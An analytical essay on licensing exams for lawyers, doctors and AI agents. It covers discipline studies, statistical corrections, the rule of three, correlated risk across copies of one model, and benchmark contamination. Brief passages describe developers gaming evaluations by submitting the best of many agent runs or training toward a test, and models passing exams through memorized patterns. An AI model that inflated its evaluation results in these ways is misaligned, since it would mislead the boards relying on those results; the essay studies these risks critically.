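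They also point out that disciplined lawyers who retook the exam between 2011 and 2018 passed only 37 times in 360 attempts. But good lawyers might do no better without studying for it. Scott and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which 16 lawyers with "super lawyer" status took a practice version of the multiple-choice section, and none of them would have passed.

Studies in other states also link the exam to discipline. In Tennessee, Jeffrey Kinsler's study of 7,256 lawyers found that needing a second attempt to pass went with double the rate of discipline among first-time passers. In Connecticut, failing the exam predicted discipline even after researchers accounted for many of the facts that a character review considers. But once they also accounted for law school rank and grades, the link was no longer statistically significant. Anderson and Muller reply that this is because grades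 predict bar scores so well. If so, that suggests the exam adds little information beyond a lawyer's grades.

### What discipline leaves out

Discipline is a poor measure of lawyers' competence, partly because it is rare. In 2019, American states disciplined about one lawyer in 400, and only a fifth of those lost their licence. Scott and colleagues add that discipline depends heavily on location. Alabama and Iowa publicly disciplined about one lawyer in 100 that year, ten times the rate in Alaska and Rhode Island.

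Discipline also falls unevenly on different kinds of lawyer. In a one-year period that California's state bar examined in 2001, sole practitioners received two-thirds of the complaints and faced 78 percent of the completed disciplinary prosecutions. A lawyer at a large firm may never handle a client's money, and a colleague may catch her missed deadline before the client hears about it. Black male lawyers in California were more likely than white male lawyers to be disbarred (1.6 against 1.0 percent), even after allowing for the number of complaints. Prosecutors who break the rules rarely face any sanction.

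Many disciplinary cases also have little to do with what the exam tests, such as those against lawyers who take clients' money or fail to return their calls. A link between scores and discipline may therefore reflect diligence or financial pressure, as it may for doctors.

### States that did not require the exam

Whatever the reason for the link, a state needs to know whether requiring the exam reduces misconduct. When Archer and colleagues reviewed the evidence on doctors, nobody had compared those who faced an exam requirement with those who didn't. Such a comparison is possible for American lawyers because some states used to let graduates of certain law schools join the bar without an exam, an arrangement known as diploma privilege. Four states abolished it in the 1980s.

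*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) used those changes to compare lawyers who had to pass the exam with lawyers who did not. For the first decade, states publicly sanctioned the two groups at similar rates. Small differences appeared after that, and larger ones after 20 years. Muller's blog post *A literature review of some studies about the bar exam* quotes the estimates from a 2020 draft. Within 25 years of joining the bar, 4.5 percent of lawyers would have received a public sanction with the exam requirement and 4.6 to 6.5 percent without it, a difference of one to 20 lawyers per 1,000.

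Wisconsin still has diploma privilege for graduates of its own law schools. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* reports that these lawyers face public discipline at the same rate as Wisconsin lawyers who took another route. Clients also complain about Wisconsin lawyers roughly as often as clients do elsewhere. Comparisons between states are weak evidence because their disciplinary systems differ so much, and the Wisconsin comparison is between graduates of different law schools. Rozema's design is stronger because it follows a change in the rules, but the two results are compatible, since an effect near the bottom of Rozema's range would be almost impossible to detect in one state.

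An effect near the top of his range might well justify an exam, but the exam has drawbacks too. Nearly 30,000 people failed in 2019, according to a study quoted in Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* California lowered its pass mark to 1390 in 2020. Anderson and Muller's formula gives a lawyer with that score about a 13 percent chance of discipline over 35 years. So even if the formula is right, keeping 100 such people out of the profession would exclude about 87 who would not have been disciplined in that time. Because sanctions take so long to appear, California won't know the effect of lowering its pass mark until well into the 2030s.

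### Why the two measures disagree

Ratings describe a lawyer's ordinary work in the first few years, as seen by people the lawyer has chosen. Discipline is rare and often comes decades into a lawyer's career. No peer in the Nevada study gave an average rating below 2.5, so the ratings could hardly identify the few lawyers who would go on to harm clients. Discipline records cannot distinguish a barely adequate lawyer from an excellent one if neither ever gets into trouble. An exam could therefore be a poor predictor of who will be good at the job and still help predict who will fail badly.

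The results also look more different than they are because researchers present them differently. Anderson and Muller's estimates imply that lawyers who failed the exam at first are about three times as likely to be disciplined as those who passed the first time. But if those who failed make up a fifth of all lawyers, the correlation is only about 0.15, since most lawyers in both groups have clean records. Anderson and Muller can therefore both warn of a substantially higher risk and call the predictive power of their measures "modest". In Nevada, the correlation between exam scores and ratings was probably between zero and 0.35. Both sets of results are consistent with a weak relationship between exam scores and later work.

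Neither measure is very informative about judgment. A lawyer who steals from a client knows the rule and breaks it. Neglect is more relevant, because a lawyer who takes on too many cases and stops answering calls has failed to recognize when to stop or get help. According to Muller's blog, Excess of Democracy, Tennessee lawyers who needed more attempts to pass were more likely to face discipline for this kind of failing, including poor communication and incompetence. The Nevada ratings include a scale for practical judgment, but raters scored all 26 skills so similarly that the results can't show whether the exam predicts judgment in particular.

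Random reviews of lawyers' files, like Ontario's reviews of doctors' practices, would be a better test, but confidentiality makes them difficult.

### Supervised work and the new bar exam

Some states are changing how they license lawyers. In Oregon, law graduates can qualify by working under a licensed lawyer and assembling a portfolio of their work, including material from client meetings and negotiations. Bar examiners assess the portfolio independently, so the decision does not rest only on a supervisor who may like the candidate. The state started with a small programme and opened it to more graduates in May 2024.

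Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman (2024), in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, studied two programmes in California, with data from more than 4,000 graduates and lawyers, because they found Oregon's related early programme too small to evaluate. They conclude that supervised practice is a valid way to assess competence, mainly because it covers more of the skills lawyers need than a two-day exam can. Like the bar examiners' case for their own exam, this argument is based on which skills the assessment covers, not on what later happens to clients. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on reliability.

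Weatherford (2025), in *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*, reports that the state's supreme court approved a new licensing system in May 2025 that combines a test of basic legal knowledge and a performance test with a period of supervised practice. Scott and colleagues say their results support this plan, partly because lawyers with more experience had higher ratings, but they caution that their study was not designed to measure the effect of experience. The plan also keeps a performance test, even though the existing one had almost no relationship with the ratings. Nevada will write and grade the new version itself, which may help, but the test will also need enough tasks to produce consistent scores.

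The same concern applies to the NextGen bar exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners introduced in July 2026. It puts less weight on legal knowledge and more on applied skills. Scott and colleagues thought their findings would still be relevant because they expected the new exam to keep versions of the multiple-choice questions and practical tasks, the time pressure, and some of the memorization. More realistic content should answer some of the critics' complaints, but the results from Nevada and the USMLE suggest that it will not necessarily make the exam a better predictor.

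There is no evidence yet on whether NextGen bar exam scores predict lawyers' later work, because the first people to take the exam have been in practice for a few months at most. Researchers could collect ratings from supervisors and judges within a year or two. A study of discipline would have to wait until at least 2036 if discipline follows the same pattern as it did for earlier lawyers in California.

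## How much can a pass tell us about rare errors?

Exam results correlate only weakly with later job performance in medicine and law, but the correlations probably understate how informative the exams are. Researchers can usually follow only the people who passed, and they compare the scores with complaints or ratings that depend partly on chance. For more than a century, psychologists have had formulas for correcting both problems. The formulas are simple, but they rest on assumptions that researchers often don't test.

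### Why observed correlations are too low

Take an invented example. Among licensed renewal agents, exam scores correlate at 0.20 with physicians' later ratings of their work. Range restriction has probably weakened this figure, because the scores of the agents that passed are bunched together. Karl Pearson published a correction for it in 1903:

corrected r = (u × r) ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation among those who passed, and u is the standard deviation of all candidates' scores divided by the standard deviation among those who passed. If r is 0.20 and u is 2, the numerator is 0.40 and the denominator is about 1.06, so the corrected correlation is 0.38.

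The formula can be checked against data from Sweden, where for six months in 2006 learner drivers at six centres could take the practical driving test even if they had failed the theory test. Wiberg and Sundström (2009), in *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range*, found that among the 1,535 people who passed the theory test, the correlation between a higher score and fewer faults on the road was 0.12. The formula raised this to 0.24. The observed correlation among all 2,254 people, including those who had failed, was 0.28. They also describe an older experiment in which the American Air Force let everyone who took its selection test start the training. The correlation between test scores and later performance was 0.18 among those it would normally have admitted and 0.64 in the whole group.

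The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, with the same scatter around it at every score, including scores below the pass mark, where there are no data. This may be false, since in the Canadian study of complaints the curve for key feature problems was flat at both ends. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of university admissions tests, warns that researchers rarely test such assumptions and tend to prefer corrections that make a test look better.

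The formula also assumes that the exam did the selecting. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this matters for hiring tests. Hiring the top half of applicants on a test cuts the spread of scores to 60 percent of what it was, so the correction is large. When an employer selects on something else, such as an interview, the spread of test scores usually stays above 90 percent and the correction is tiny. Researchers, including Sackett and colleagues by their own admission, had often applied the large correction in both cases. The paper estimates that this inflated the average correlations for many hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20.

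A lenient exam also restricts the range of scores very little. If scores follow a bell curve and 5 percent of candidates fail, a correlation of 0.20 among those who pass corresponds to only 0.22 among all candidates. The USMLE excludes so few people that their absence can hardly be hiding a strong correlation.

Charles Spearman's correction, from 1904, deals with an unreliable outcome measure:

corrected r = r ÷ √(reliability of the outcome measure)

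Suppose two physicians rate the same agents and their ratings correlate at 0.5. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.20 between exam scores and ratings by the square root of 0.5 gives 0.28, an estimate of how well the exam would predict a perfectly consistent rating. This assumes that the errors in the ratings are random. If the physicians and the exam's graders both favor agents that write fluently, the observed correlation is already too high and the formula raises it further. The exam's unreliability needs no correction, because a board has to base its decision on the scores it actually gets.

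Applying both corrections to the invented example raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.51, and the share of variation explained from 4 to 26 percent, without any new data. A board should therefore also ask for the uncorrected figure and the evidence for each assumption.

### Most of those who fail are safe

Even a fairly strong correlation leaves a board with a problem, because the board has to decide about one candidate at a time and dangerous candidates are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 percent of 10,000 candidates are dangerous, and that an exam fails half of these and 10 percent of the rest.

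| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Not dangerous | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All candidates | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only about 9 percent of those who fail are dangerous, and about 1.1 percent of those who pass still are. In symbols, the first figure is

b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, meaning the share of all candidates who are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous candidates who fail, and f is the share of the others who fail.

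This is a decent exam. A dangerous candidate is five times as likely to fail as a safe one, and the exam nearly halves the risk of licensing a dangerous one. But it fails almost ten safe candidates for every dangerous one. A false failure is a serious loss for a person who has spent years in training. It matters much less for software, which a developer can fix and resubmit, so a board could reasonably accept more false failures among AI agents than among people.

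This problem gets worse as the danger gets rarer. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9 percent of positive results are correct.

Exam bodies often report the overall accuracy of their decisions instead, which Margolis and colleagues recommend because the public understands it more easily than measurement error. But accuracy is a poor guide when few candidates deserve to fail. The exam in the table classifies 89 percent of candidates correctly, whereas passing everyone would classify 98 percent correctly. Schauber and Homer, in *Challenging the norm*, found that 50 questions were enough, on average, to classify 95 percent of candidates correctly on exams that 5 percent or fewer fail. If 5 percent of candidates deserve to fail, a board could match that accuracy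 by passing everyone.

A board most needs to know s, the share of dangerous candidates that the exam catches. Nobody can measure s for doctors, because that would mean letting people who failed treat patients. For AI, a board could commission deliberately faulty agents, such as ones trained to ignore any mention of bleeding, and count how many fail the exam. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends such a "positive control" for tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model. Kaur reports that developers routinely build suitable models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. A planted fault may be easier to find than an unintended one.

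### Five attempts at the exam

Retakes weaken the exam further. With probability q of passing each time, the chance of passing at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A candidate with a 20 percent chance of passing on each attempt has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. In the invented example, each dangerous candidate had a 50 percent chance of passing, which rises to 97 percent over five attempts. Only about six of the 200 dangerous candidates would then fail all five, and 1.9 percent of those who passed would be dangerous, almost the same as if there had been no exam.

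Real attempts are not independent, because a weak candidate tends to stay weak. *The second time around* (2010) reports that people who retake written exams usually gain points but still pass much less often than first-time candidates. The simple calculation is therefore closer to a worst case for people. More complex formulas, such as those in *Error Rates in Competency Testing When Test Retaking Is Permitted* (Huynh, 1990), allow for differences in candidates' abilities.

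Retaking an exam many times is more realistic for AI agents, which a developer can adjust between attempts. Margolis and colleagues list some remedies, including averaging a candidate's scores across attempts and raising the pass mark for each new attempt. Raising the pass mark could violate human candidates' right to equal treatment, but a board could probably defend it for software. Neither remedy covers attempts the board never sees. For example, a developer can write its own practice exams, run 50 versions of an agent through them and submit the one that did best.

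### What 300 clean cases prove

So far each agent has been either dangerous or safe. In practice, every agent will have some rate of dangerous errors, and the board wants to know that the rate is low. Suppose the renewal agent handles 300 independent test cases without one. If its true error rate is p, the probability of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible is the one that would produce a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

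1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take the natural logarithm of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n × p = 3.
4. Therefore p = 3 ÷ n.

By the statistical rule of three, if an agent makes no dangerous errors in n test cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 dangerous errors in a million renewals. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases.

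James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized the rule of three in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) used it to caution surgeons. Published series of keyhole appendix and gall bladder operations had reported no deaths or lost limbs from surgical injury to a major blood vessel. By the rule, the risk could still have been as high as four in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

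A single error sharply increases the number of cases an exam needs. For AI systems that learn by trial and error, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. By the same method, showing a rate below one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 47,000 cases if the agent makes one error and 63,000 if it makes two. The board must also fix the number of cases beforehand. An agent with a 1 percent error rate has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 cases without an error. If its developer can start again with fresh cases after every failure, the agent has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts.

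The 1 percent is an upper limit, and the agent's true error rate may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) objects to relying on such cautious limits because they can distort later decisions. It recommends combining the test result with whatever else is known: "It is better to be candid than conservative." For the renewal agent, that might include an earlier version's record on 100,000 requests. This is sensible, but the board would have to decide how closely the new version resembles the old one, and the developer has an interest in exaggerating the resemblance.

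Many existing tests are large enough to detect common errors but much too small to reliably detect rare ones. Kaur examined eight question sets that developers use to test model safety. Seven had at least the 299 questions needed to rule out a 1 percent error rate, but none had the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. A model that fails on one in 1,000 requests has a 59 percent chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

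### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

The best-known application of this arithmetic is a RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). It calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, whose crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

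That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, or for about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it, and a smaller difference would take even longer to demonstrate.

Less serious outcomes are much easier to test. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate as low as human drivers'. The same fleet could cover that distance in two months. But a good record on injuries is only indirect evidence about deaths.

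Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. They recommended simulations and other new test methods, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Driverless fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, so the waiting times are out of date, but the mileages still hold for those death rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a comment on a mailing list for safety engineers, added that the test miles must include the same range and frequency of conditions that human drivers face. A million miles in dry, sunny suburbs would prove little about safety on icy mountain roads.

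The renewal agent can be tested faster than a car. It could answer 30,000 simulated messages overnight, because a developer can run many copies at once. Grading the replies would take much longer, 1,000 hours if a physician spent two minutes on each. A board that used another AI to grade them would first have to establish that grader's error rate.

### When one model does the work of a thousand people

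The arithmetic changes again once an agent is licensed, because every copy of a model shares its faults. If a region needs 1,000 people to handle prescription renewals, and each has an independent 2 percent risk of being dangerous, about 20 of them will be dangerous. The number will almost always be between 10 and 30, and the chance that none is dangerous is practically zero.

Now suppose one AI model does all of this work and also has a 2 percent risk of being dangerous. There is a 98 percent chance that no patient is exposed to a dangerous practitioner and a 2 percent chance that every patient is. If a dangerous model does as much harm per case as a dangerous person, the expected harm is the same, since 2 percent of 1,000 is 20. But the spread is very different. The standard deviation of the number of dangerous practitioners is

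√(N × b × (1 − b) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

where N is the number of practitioners, b is the risk for each, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. For independent people, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 4. For copies of one model, ρ is 1 and it is 140.

A health system can cope with harm from 20 bad practitioners spread over time more easily than with harm from the same fault in every clinic in the same week. If it all came at once, hospitals could run out of beds and the insurer could run out of money. A patient who sought a second opinion at another clinic would get the same answer from the same model.

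However, a fault shared by every copy of a model may be easier to find. One doctor usually treats too few patients for a slightly raised death rate to show, but a model's cases can all be pooled. One update can also fix every copy, while a medical board has to find 20 dangerous doctors one by one. So whether a single model is worse than a thousand people depends largely on how quickly someone notices the fault.

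Licensing several models would spread the risk. With ten independent models sharing the work equally, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises to 18 percent, but each would reach only a tenth of the patients. However, the ten companies may build on the same underlying model, in which case their risks are not independent.

The 2 percent figure is also harder to justify for a model. A medical board can look back at thousands of earlier doctors, but only a few comparable AI agents exist, so the figure would be mostly guesswork. If it were right, passing the exam described above would reduce it to 1.1 percent. About 11 of every 1,000 human practitioners who passed would then be dangerous, whereas with a single model there would be a 1.1 percent chance that every patient is exposed.

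### Larger exams and exact replays

Examiners can, however, give an AI agent a much longer exam than they could give a person, and they can repeat a question without the agent remembering it. An examiner could send the light-headed patient's message 1,000 times and find that the agent renews the lisinopril without asking any questions in three of the runs. They could then remove the remark about hot weather and see whether that number changes. If the developer keeps the exact version of the agent and its random settings, an examiner can also try to reproduce a particular mistake.

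Such repetition is necessary because language models often answer the same question differently. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused harmful requests, and ran each request 20 times with different random settings. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 only 92.5 percent of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero after the first few runs and rose with more runs. An exam that includes each question only once could therefore miss errors that will occur in a busy clinic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a service that handles a million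 renewals a month would make about 100 dangerous errors a month.

But replays are not new cases. An agent that handles one message correctly 30,000 times has shown almost nothing about other messages. Variations on a theme have the same weakness to a lesser degree, and Kaur adjusts for it by dividing the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. This is the same factor that widened the spread for copies of one model. Suppose an exam's 30,000 messages are really 1,200 situations in 25 versions each, with a correlation of 0.1. They are worth roughly 8,800 independent cases, so a clean result would rule out an error rate of about one in 2,900, not one in 10,000. Developers' published results often lack the details for this adjustment. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied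 and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined their reports of zero or nearly zero failures and found one based on repeated attempts at a single task and others that did not give the number of trials.

No number of questions helps if they are the wrong ones. Suppose that in one real message out of 100, the patient mentions a worrying symptom in the middle of a request about something else, and that the exam contains no such messages. The agent's error rate in the clinic is then

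(1 − w) × p₁ + w × p₂

where w is the share of messages of the kind the exam leaves out, p₁ is the error rate on the kinds it includes, and p₂ is the error rate on the kind it leaves out. A longer exam gives a better estimate of p₁ and no information about p₂. If the agent misses every buried symptom, it could answer 30 million exam questions perfectly and still make 10,000 errors in a million renewals. To claim a rate below one in 10,000 on the exam alone, the board would have to know that fewer than one real message in 10,000 is of a kind the exam omits.

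Kaur found signs of such a mismatch in two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. Part of that gap is deliberate, because the requests imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. Nobody has a large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

A renewal exam could avoid the problem by drawing its questions at random from real patients' messages, but most of them would be routine. If one message in 100 contains something worrying, a random sample of 30,000 includes only about 300 that test the agent's judgment. The examiners could use those 300 alone. If the agent handled them all safely, its error rate on worrying messages would be at most about 1 percent. Such messages make up 1 percent of the total, so its overall error rate would be at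 most about one in 10,000. Grading all 30,000 messages and finding no errors would give the same limit, but with 100 times as much grading. The limit from the 300 messages holds only if the agent makes no dangerous errors on the messages the examiners set aside as routine.

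## Does an exam measure the same thing in an AI as in a person?

Nearly every doctor in the studies of exam scores and patient outcomes had also been through medical school and years of supervised hospital work. Gray and colleagues found that fewer patients died under high-scoring hospitalists, but all the hospitalists they compared had finished residency. Their result shows what a higher score adds to that training, but we can't infer from it what a score is worth without the training. Most pilots and lawyers also train before their exams.

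Exam scores may predict outcomes for two reasons. The first is that knowledge helps patients, because a doctor who knows that black stools can mean bleeding will ask about them. This should hold for an AI agent too, if it uses what it knows. The second is that people who score high also tend to be diligent and to have trained at better hospitals, and an AI model's score is evidence of neither. The human studies don't show how much of the correlation comes from knowledge, and a board has little reason to expect the rest of it to hold for an AI.

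### Equal scores, unequal judgment

Before comparing scores across two populations, testing specialists look for measurement invariance. It means that candidates with the same level of an attribute are equally likely to get any given score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ (xi) is the attribute, y is a particular level of that attribute, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. If the attribute is judgment and we already know how good a candidate's judgment is, learning that the candidate is an AI should not change the score we expect.

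The usual way to check is to fit a simple model to each group:

score = α + λ × ξ + error

λ (lambda) is how strongly the score depends on the attribute, and α (alpha) is the average score of a candidate who has none of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judgment (ξ) runs from 0 to 10. On a renewal exam, people score 40 + 5ξ on average, while AI agents, which remember far more pharmacology, score 70 + 2ξ. A score of 80 then corresponds to a judgment of 8 in a person and 5 in an agent. If the pass mark is 70, a person needs a judgment of 6 to pass, but an agent can pass with a judgment of 0.

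Even if an exam measures judgment the same way in people and AI agents, it might not predict harm equally well in both groups. A person and an agent with equal judgment could still cause different amounts of harm in the clinic, because the person is more careful or the agent never gets tired.

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to an AI with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero would not mean the robot had died. Their main evidence comes from personality tests, where invariance fails badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes a study in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers were consistent enough to look reliable, but did not group into the five traits that the test finds in people. A high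 reliability coefficient for an AI's exam results would therefore not prove that the exam measures the same thing in the AI as in doctors.

Personality is probably a harder case than medicine, though. A question about shyness has no right answer, whereas lisinopril can harm a fetus whether a person or an AI prescribes it. *Psychometric Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence Performance in Cardiology Residency* offers closer evidence, from 199 questions that trainee cardiologists had also answered. Claude Opus 4.6 got 86 percent right, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 got 82 to 83 percent. These models answered 92 to 96 percent of the easy questions correctly but only 65 to 74 percent of those that were hard for people. When they were wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer as the trainees.

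On individual questions, however, human and AI performance correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.30. The correlation is low partly because a model that answers more than 80 percent of questions correctly leaves little variation to measure. The study suggests that people and AI models find some of the same questions hard, but it does not test whether a person and a model with the same score do equally good work.

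### From a bare pass to 95 percent

AI models began to pass licensing exams around 2023. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* reported that the original ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and GPT-4 soon passed all three without special medical training. GPT-4 also reportedly beat about 90 percent of human candidates on the bar exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, more conservative estimate that put its score between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Bergman and colleagues want an AI to reach the human median, so under a rule like theirs, the method of converting the score to a percentile could have decided whether GPT-4 qualified.

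That dispute is now out of date for medical exams. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026 on 1,273 questions from the USMLE. All of them beat the human pass mark of 60 percent, and the best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 94.7 percent. The test did not include Anthropic's models or Google's Gemini, so the best available score may well be higher. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6 and 97.2 percent on Japan's medical licensing exam.

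Results in other professions are more uneven. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models 14 Korean licensing exams. Most of these require at least 40 percent in every subject and 60 percent overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly higher average but passed only 10, because high scores in one subject could not make up for failing another. Several models met the standard for most medical licences but failed nearly all the legal ones, which depend on Korean law.

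Training and reference books can take a model from failing a licensing exam to the borderline of passing. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on one workstation, on 14 past papers on engineering fundamentals from the US exam for nuclear reactor operators. Each paper had about 50 questions and a pass mark of 80 percent. The model averaged 52 percent and failed every paper. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 questions from the official question bank, with explanations that a stronger model had written, and let it consult engineering handbooks. It passed eight of the 14, with an average of 79.8 percent. A borderline candidate with an 80 percent chance of getting each question right would do about as well by luck, passing a 50-question paper about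 58 percent of the time, or eight times in 14.

Hwang and colleagues limit their claim to generic knowledge. A human operator must also pass an operating test and a written exam about a particular plant, so even 14 passes would have covered only part of the requirements. They see the model as a possible aid to a licensed operator, not a replacement. But they also write that strong results on professional exams are evidence of real expertise "rather than superficial pattern matching", and several other groups have tested that idea.

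### Changing the questions

If a model reasons through a medical question, it should reject the remaining options when the right answer is removed. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from the same USMLE-based set. A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of them.

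Accuracy on those 68 questions fell from 93 to 84 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96 to 79 percent for o3-mini, both of which reason at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81 to 43 percent. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar patterns. That seems right, but no doctors took the altered questions, and they may also find it harder to reject every option than to recognize a good one. Either way, the renewal agent needs this skill, because if renewing the lisinopril and refusing it are both wrong, it has to notice that it should do something else.

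Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tried a broader version on 21 models, some of them much newer. They used "none of the answers is correct" for some questions, removed the options from others, and asked the model to pick out every true statement in a third group. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28 points lower in English and 31 points lower in Polish than on the original questions. Some of that drop comes from the format, because a guesser picks the right option out of five one time in five, but the exact set of true statements out of five only one time in 32. The effect clearly persists in 2026, at least in open models, but the 28-point drop is not comparable with Bedi's figures.

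Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options and asked models to answer in their own words. Average accuracy fell from 82 to 51 percent, and the two models built for medicine fell furthest. Patients don't supply four options to choose from, so the lower figure is arguably more relevant to a clinic. But it may be too low, because another AI marked the answers against the official key. When Lasik and colleagues compared an AI marker with medical experts, the two agreed substantially but not completely (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They sometimes disagreed over answers that fitted a reasonable reading of the question but not the one the examiners intended.

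*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image, such as an X-ray. GPT-5 got 66 percent right with the image and 38 percent without it, although random guessing would give 20 percent. Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, and GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20 percent. The original wrong options had apparently been helping it guess the right one.

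Without the images, GPT-4o scored 3.4 percent, the lowest of the models tested, because it usually refused to answer. It arguably showed the best judgment, since a doctor who has not received an X-ray should ask for it. The prompts told the models to reply only with one of the options, so the others were following instructions. A licensing exam that gave no credit for declining would also penalize such refusals, which would give developers a reason to train their agents not to refuse.

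In a last variation, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Newer models did better than older ones even on the altered questions, so medical AI has made real progress, but less than the original scores suggest.

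### Questions the model has seen before

A model may also do well because the exam was in its training data, a problem known as contamination. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes an early example from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later. Outsiders can seldom check training data directly. Another group examined 30 prominent models in October 2024 and found that only nine came with any information about overlap between training and test data.

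Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorization by showing each model only a question's four answer options and asking it to write the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, which is hard to explain unless they had seen many of them before. But accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorized questions do not seem to account for most of the score. This does not rule out contamination, because a model may have seen a question without being able to reproduce it.

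*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* similarly found that the models did about equally well on published questions and on new ones that experts had written for the study. Their scores were close to perfect on both, so a small advantage from memorizing the published questions would have been hard to see.

A board can largely avoid contamination by writing new questions and keeping them secret. Hong and colleagues use the latest official Korean exam papers to reduce this risk, and found no overlap with the web text they checked. Stopping a developer from training toward the test is harder, because the developer needs only a large supply of similar questions. The reactor exam is an extreme case, since 40 of the 50 questions on each paper came straight from a public bank and five more were reworded from it. Hwang and colleagues removed exact copies of the test questions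 before training their model, but reworded versions could remain in the training data.

Trainee operators also study old questions, but they have usually spent months learning how a plant runs as well. Gemma 4's improvement came from the questions, their explanations and the handbooks, so it may have learned reactor physics or only how to answer this exam's questions about it. An exam in a different format could help to show which. The same doubt would apply to any AI licensing exam that kept the same format from year to year, because developers have good reason to train their models for it.

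### Tests designed for judgment

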